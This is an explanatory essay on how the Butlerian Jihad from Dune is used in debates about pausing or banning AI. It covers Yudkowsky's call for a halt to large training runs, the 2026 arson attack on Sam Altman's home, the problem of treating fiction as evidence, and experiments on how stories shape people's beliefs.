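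Barnett also argues that a very long pause would probably need a global police state, because training AI gets cheaper every year and any country that broke the pause could become immensely rich. If so, a pause could lead to harsh rule like that in *Dune*, which few campaigners want. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race is the bigger threat to freedom, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They also hope that banning research will stop the cost of training from falling, so that only large clusters of chips need monitoring. This answers part of the objection, but it depends on governments being able to police research, some of which needs only a few people and ordinary computers.

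The second argument for the label is that some proposals to stop AI involve force. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that a six-month pause was far too short, and that the halt to large training runs had to be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wrote that countries should shut down all the big computer clusters and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. Under LessWrong's copy of the article, *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, a commenter thought that whether these proposals were reasonable depended on how likely extinction was. At a risk of around 1%, the commenter wrote, most people would call them deranged, but at 50% or more "we all become Butlerian Jihadists."

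Yudkowsky soon added two replies to his critics. He wrote that he had not proposed a nuclear first strike, and that his concern was that a nuclear power might retaliate after a conventional one. He also objected to people who described a call for law and treaty as a call for violence. All law ultimately rests on force, but he thinks lawful force is importantly different from unlawful force. This is a good answer to the charge that he told readers to attack data centres, but it doesn't make his plan peaceful, and he didn't claim that it did. He added that people could reasonably argue that the plan didn't justify the force it would require.

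Of the proposals discussed here, Yudkowsky's comes closest to the Jihad, because he wants to shut down machines that already exist and accepts the risk of a terrible war. But he wants governments to act together to gain time for making superintelligence safe, which he guessed could take thirty years or more. The threat of force alone is a weak reason to use the label, because much of the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons would then count as a Butlerian Jihad too. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

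### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The phrase came up in a criminal case in April 2026. Prosecutors allege that at about four in the morning on 10 April, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It started a small fire on a gate and injured nobody. According to the authorities' account in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026), within an hour he was at OpenAI's headquarters, hitting the glass doors with a chair and telling guards that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Officials say he was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman.

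Federal prosecutors charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives. In May he pleaded not guilty to state charges, including attempted murder, according to the Associated Press story *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). On 8 July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). At that point no court had convicted him, and his lawyer accused the district attorney of presenting a "false narrative".

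McBryde gave the suspect's screen name as "Butlerian Jihadist". Longview Investigations, which produces a podcast about AI, gives it as "Butlerian Jihad". Its version is probably more reliable, because its reporters had found him months earlier on Stop AI's Discord server and interviewed him in January. Stop AI says he introduced himself on its forum and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. After someone told him firmly that it would, he stopped posting.

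He had also joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack. PauseAI said that he had no role in the group and had posted 34 messages on the server, none with an explicit call to violence, although it had flagged one as "ambiguous". Goldman quotes a post from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Both groups condemned the attack, as did Aguirre, who said that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI".

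### Do warnings of extinction lead to violence?

Some critics blamed the people who warn that AI could kill everyone. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that when prominent figures like Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent, it shouldn't be surprising if someone takes extreme action. She thinks young, anxious followers can become radicalised even if nobody calls for violence. She also pointed to an earlier warning sign from November 2025, when OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices. Stop AI says it removed him that year.

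The January interview partly supports her view. The suspect told Longview Investigations that arguments by Yudkowsky and others had drawn him into the subject, and that the other side mostly lacked good answers. So the warnings probably shaped what he believed. It is much harder to show that they led him to violence, if he did what prosecutors allege. The same warnings have reached a huge number of people, including the heads of AI companies, some of whom have given similar warnings.

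Campaigners answer that they offer an alternative to violence. Elmore describes her work as "democratic change through democratic means", and Valerie Sizemore, a leader of Stop AI, said nonviolent organising matters even more after the attack because it gives people something else to do. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame such acts on the mere existence of these groups. He thinks ignoring people's concerns can itself cause resentment and, at the margins, violence.

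Weiss-Blatt reasonably argues that campaigners should consider how a frightened listener will take their words. "It's time to act" means something different to a person who believes everyone is about to die. But if the danger is real, keeping quiet about it could lead to far more deaths than a rare attack would. Whether the warnings are justified depends mostly on whether they are true, and a crime is not evidence either way.

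The screen name is even weaker evidence about the phrase itself. It suggests that the suspect liked the idea of a revolt against machines, or at least liked *Dune*. He could easily have chosen it after he made up his mind about AI, and he credited real people's arguments for his views. Tens of thousands of people had already liked a joke that used the same words. To show that the phrase makes violence more likely, someone would have to compare people who use it with similar people who don't, which isn't possible with a single defendant.

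## What goes wrong when people reason about AI from Dune?

Some people go beyond using the Jihad as a label and cite how it went, or the society it left behind, to show what would happen if people banned AI. They are relying on fictional evidence, which means treating a story's events as if they showed what happens in the real world. Yudkowsky warned against this long before he called for a halt to large training runs. LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence* traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003, and he set out the argument in a 2007 essay.

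### Stories as precedents

Yudkowsky (2007) writes in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that when he tried to introduce people to advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing he heard was a comparison with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He says people mistakenly treat such stories as historical cases, although hardly anyone believes they are prophecies. Someone hears a proposal to build a very smart AI and asks whether that led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, in the tone they might use to ask about a war on another planet.

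Yudkowsky admits to having treated fiction as evidence himself. In a discussion of an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in intelligence), someone remarked that the novelist Vernor Vinge didn't seem to think that connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, citing Tunç Blumenthal, a character in one of Vinge's novels. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was treating a fictional character as a real person. He could properly conclude only that Vinge had chosen to write Tunç that way, which might or might not reflect Vinge's best guess about the future.

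Novelists choose their plots for many reasons other than how likely they are. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who points out that a film in which humanity dies out without warning wouldn't be much fun to watch, although this may be far more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots. A story about a war against machines needs two sides that can fight each other, and real AI might not lead to such a war.

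### What reading Dune should do to a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the problem precise. In terms of odds, it is:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a ban on AI would lead to feudalism, which is odds of 1 to 9. (The numbers in this example and the next are illustrations, not estimates.) They then read *Dune*, where a ban on thinking machines exists alongside an emperor and hereditary great houses. If Herbert was just as likely to write this whether or not bans cause feudalism, the fraction in brackets equals 1, and the person's belief should stay at 10%.

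Now suppose a historian studies past bans and finds a pattern that would be three times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. The odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. The finding might be duller to read about than Herbert's novel, but it depends on how the world works, while the novel's plot doesn't have to.

Herbert probably would have put both a ban on computers and a feudal society in Dune even if he didn't think one caused the other. He needed computers out of the story, and he told an interviewer that he saw feudalism as a natural condition that people fall into, which would mean it can arise with or without a ban.

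A story can still be weak evidence if its author knows the subject and is sincerely trying to predict the future, because it then reflects an informed opinion. But the author's non-fiction is a better place to look for that opinion. In his 1980 guide to home computers, Herbert predicted that bans would drive computers underground, though this is only one enthusiast's opinion.

### Why detail misleads

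Stories persuade partly through detail, but each added detail makes a prediction less likely to come true. Yudkowsky shows why novelists can't write honest forecasts with a parody in which the hero creeps through an alien spacecraft, holding a weapon that has a 30% chance of being a titanium sword, a 20% chance of being an iron crowbar and a 45% chance of being a black discus. Nobody would read a whole book like that, so a novelist has to choose one weapon and one future.

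The Jihad has five steps: people hand most of their thinking over to machines, a few people use the machines to rule the rest, the rest revolt, the revolt succeeds, and the ban that follows lasts for thousands of years. Suppose each step has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is then 0.7⁵, or about 17%. But each step sounds likely and makes the story easier to picture, so a reader may think the whole sequence is likely too.

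This calculation can mislead in the other direction. The 17% is the chance of one particular route, and many others may lead to a similar outcome. For example, a government could ban AI without any revolt. Someone who lists enough steps can make almost any danger look remote, so the calculation is a reason to doubt a detailed story but doesn't show that AI is safe.

The story also affects which questions people ask. Yudkowsky compares this to a debate in which one side chooses the terms. He thinks most of the work in predicting the future is narrowing a vast number of possibilities to a few worth examining, and that a person who starts with "*The Matrix*, yes or no?" has skipped that work. Asking whether the world needs a Butlerian Jihad has the same effect. It suggests a war between people and machines that ends in a total ban, and it leaves out the limits on computation, liability rules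 and temporary halts that most campaigners propose.

### One plot, opposite lessons

Readers draw opposite conclusions about banning AI from the plot of the Jihad. If it were evidence on the question, they should at least roughly agree on what it supports.

Compact pointed to the Mentats and the Guild to suggest that people would become more capable without machines to rely on. The Blaze's article on *Dune* and human achievement similarly says the most important lesson is that humanity "has regained control of itself", and urges readers to develop their unused potential. Verdict, a technology news site, uses the same examples to argue against a ban. It treats the Mentats and the Guild as substitutes for computers with serious drawbacks, describes the Guild's pilots as "grotesque", and notes that the planet Ix kept testing the limits of the law. It concludes that a total ban would do harm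 as well as good, "as proven in Dune", and would be pointless because the technology would come back.

A novel can't prove whether bans on technology work. Real bans have a mixed record, as the moratoriums on human cloning and recombinant DNA show. Verdict's advice to regulate AI and worry mainly about the people who might misuse it is reasonable, but the example of the Ixians doesn't support it.

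In the LessWrong essay "Leto among the Machines", Virgil Kurkjian uses Goodhart's law to explain why the people of *Dune* would ban even simple computers, which threaten no one's life. Under this law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A simple program has to rely on simple signals, such as whether a job applicant has a master's degree, and people soon learn to produce the signal without the quality behind it. Kurkjian wants gifted people to make such decisions instead. He also admires the feudal society of *Dune*, which others see as a drawback of the ban, for staying stable for ten thousand years and keeping a great danger away.

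Most of his argument about Goodhart's law could stand without the novels, though bureaucrats with paper forms can cause the same trouble. His claim about stability depends on the novels, because the empire that lasted ten thousand years is Herbert's invention.

One commenter on the essay thought the real lesson was about coordination. The commenter argued that instilling a deep hatred of all computers would work better than forbidding only the dangerous ones if the goal was to keep strong AI away for ten thousand years. Adamas Nemesis' *Nemesis Among the Machines*, a blogger's reply to Kurkjian, uses the plot to recommend keeping the machines and putting them under people willing to use their own judgement. It also predicts that time will prove Herbert right and that computers will never be more than tools, but it bases this prediction about real technology partly on an invented history in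 which computers never seem to have developed wills of their own.

In The Blaze, Poulos treats the nuclear destruction of Earth as a warning about where a war on machines leads. His is the only one of these lessons that depends entirely on the prequels, because Herbert never described the war. Kurkjian relies on Herbert's characters and tells readers to avoid the later books, but his summary of the war, in which AI nearly wipes out humanity, is closer to the prequels than to anything Herbert wrote. Verdict and Adamas Nemesis draw mainly on Herbert's novels.

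Poulos also asks whether anyone should trust spiritual guidance from a fictional jihad. That is a good question, and it applies to his own use of the burnt Earth. If the Jihad isn't evidence that a holy war would save people, it is no better as evidence that one would destroy them.

### What experiments have found

Yudkowsky suspected that films distort judgement more than people realize. Researchers have since tested whether stories change what people believe and what they approve of, though none of the experiments described here used *Dune*.

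Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments on dystopian fiction, the first with 272 adults recruited online and the others with 406 and 293 college-age people. They randomly assigned some participants to read a passage from a dystopian novel and watch scenes from the film version. The others saw something different or nothing. Everyone then rated, on a 100-point scale, how justified various actions would be against a government that people see as unjust.

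Across the three experiments, *The Hunger Games*, a story about a rebellion against a cruel elite, raised the average rating for armed rebellion from 20 to 27, for violent protest from 21 to 27, and for property damage from 28 to 34. Approval of civil disobedience didn't change. Jones and Paris write on the political science site Good Authority that they also tested whether any violent film would have the same effect. In the second experiment, violent clips from the *Fast and Furious* films, which have no such political plot, produced no significant increase.

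The third experiment compared *The Hunger Games* with real news reports and footage of protests in Thailand in 2013 and 2014. Jones and Paris conclude that fiction can sometimes be more powerful than news, but this result is weaker than it sounds. People who saw *The Hunger Games* rated violent protest and armed rebellion only about 5 points higher than people who saw nothing. Neither difference was statistically significant, even with one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction. The gap with the news group was slightly larger, partly because that group approved of violence a little less than people who saw nothing.

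The experiments suggest that a story of justified revolt can make people somewhat more accepting of violence, at least when they answer a questionnaire. Average acceptance stayed far below the middle of the scale, however, and Jones and Paris think dystopian fiction is very unlikely to send people into the streets by itself. It is also unclear whether Herbert's novels would have the same effect, since the Jihad happens long before they begin and his characters disagree about it. The prequels, in which slaves rise up against a cruel machine ruler, are closer to what Jones and Paris tested. A shift of a few points in an average also does little to explain one person's actions, such as the attack on Altman's home in April 2026.

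Nobody seems to have directly replicated these experiments. The nearest study is described in PsyPost's *Reading The Hunger Games can reduce prejudice and promote collective action* (2020). Researchers randomly assigned 89 Italian high school students either to read the *Hunger Games* books during the school year or not to read them. But the readers also met to discuss key passages, so it is hard to separate the effect of the books from that of the discussions.

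A 2018 study by the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, which they summarise on Good Authority, is closer to the debate about AI. Campaigners against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and opponents of a ban accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to scare the public. Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots". They asked half the sample about science fiction films before asking about the weapons, and the other half afterwards.

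Neither change had a significant effect overall. People who had seen many science fiction films were more likely to oppose the weapons. Asking about films first strengthened that opposition, but only among the keenest fans. Young and Carpenter didn't assign people to watch films, so fans may differ in other ways. Other surveys have found that people who watch more science fiction are more favourable to some new technologies, including AI. If the results for killer robots carry over to *Dune*, mentioning the Jihad would do little to change the public's views, though it might affect people who already love the books.

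Stories can also teach people false information. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) ran three experiments in which people read short stories containing true and false information about the real world, then took a general knowledge test. Readers used information from the stories to answer the questions, including the false information, and reading the stories more than once increased the effect. They knew they were drawing on the stories, but they also became more likely to think they had known the information before the experiment, even when it was false.

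It is hard to protect people from this. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Marsh and Lisa Fazio found that warning students about errors didn't make them rely on the stories any less. Asking them to press a key whenever they noticed an error helped, but didn't remove the effect. In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), readers picked up errors even on questions they had earlier answered correctly with the highest confidence.

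These experiments concerned small facts that could easily be true. Readers of *Dune* won't come to believe that the Spacing Guild exists. Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023) reviewed the research in *Memory of Fictional Information* and concluded that people mostly keep fact and fiction apart. But readers could still absorb a general assumption that sounds like common sense, such as the idea that forbidden technology always returns or that people grow stronger when they lose their tools. This is a guess, because none of these experiments tested such beliefs.

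### What fiction is good for

*Dune* can still be useful in discussions about AI, because a story can suggest a possibility that nobody has considered, and people can then look for evidence about it elsewhere. Feldman (2024), in *The Voice*, starts from the Bene Gesserit's ability to control people by the way they speak. He suggests that generative AI could influence people individually and on an industrial scale, and that similar AI could warn them about manipulation, like the Bene Gesserit who detects lies for the emperor. He tested the second idea on a recreation of a fraudulent email from a well-known hack of American Democrats. The language model GPT-4 classified it as "almost certainly malicious", citing its urgent tone and suspicious link.

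One email is a very small test, but it tests real software, and the novel only supplied the idea. Elsewhere Feldman slips into using fiction as evidence. He warns that attempts at social control have terrible unintended results, citing the fictional Bene Gesserit breeding programme alongside the American prohibition of alcohol.

Researchers can also run experiments on imagined futures. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes simulating future technologies, randomly assigning people to different versions and measuring their behavior. It acknowledges that scientists have good reason to worry about whether such results are valid, because people may act differently in a simulation than in the real future. Even so, observing how people react provides evidence that a novel can't.

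Fiction is also useful for thinking about values. Whether a ban on thinking machines would work is a factual question, but whether people would want to live without them depends partly on what they care about. A reader who feels that something important is at stake in "Man may not be replaced" has learned something about their own values, even though the war is fictional. Gander and colleagues note that fiction lets people explore real ideas and social issues safely. It also gives them shared shorthand, such as "men with machines" for the idea that the danger lies in who controls AI, provided that the listener knows the book and doesn't think of Omnius instead.

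### Restating the argument without Dune

A reader can test whether an argument depends on fictional evidence by restating it without mentioning *Dune*. If nothing is missing, the novel was only an illustration. The argument may still be wrong, but people can judge it on its merits.

These problems barely affect Hoel's moral case. His objections to failed minds, slavery and abomination don't depend on the Jihad, and they have the same weaknesses with or without it.

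The restated argument does lose Dune's picture of a civilisation obeying such a rule for thousands of years. Hoel wants society to refuse strong AI on principle, so he needs a reason to think it could keep refusing. He could start with real taboos, such as the one on human cloning. But cloning never offered companies and armies anything like the advantages they expect from AI, so a taboo on AI would probably be harder to maintain.

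The claim that bans cause feudalism is much weaker. Without *Dune*, it is a prediction that power would pass to hereditary rulers if people gave up advanced AI, with no reason given. History counts against it, because every society before the mid-twentieth century lacked electronic computers, and some were democracies.

A better argument from the same starting point is that a ban might make rare human skills more valuable, and a group that controlled the training could become powerful, as the Guild does. A government could also use the surveillance needed to enforce a ban to target its opponents. These concerns are serious, but they depend on how the ban works, and evidence about them would have to come from professional monopolies, arms control and police powers. Anyone who raises them also has to consider what would happen without a ban, since a few companies with very powerful AI could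 dominate everyone else.
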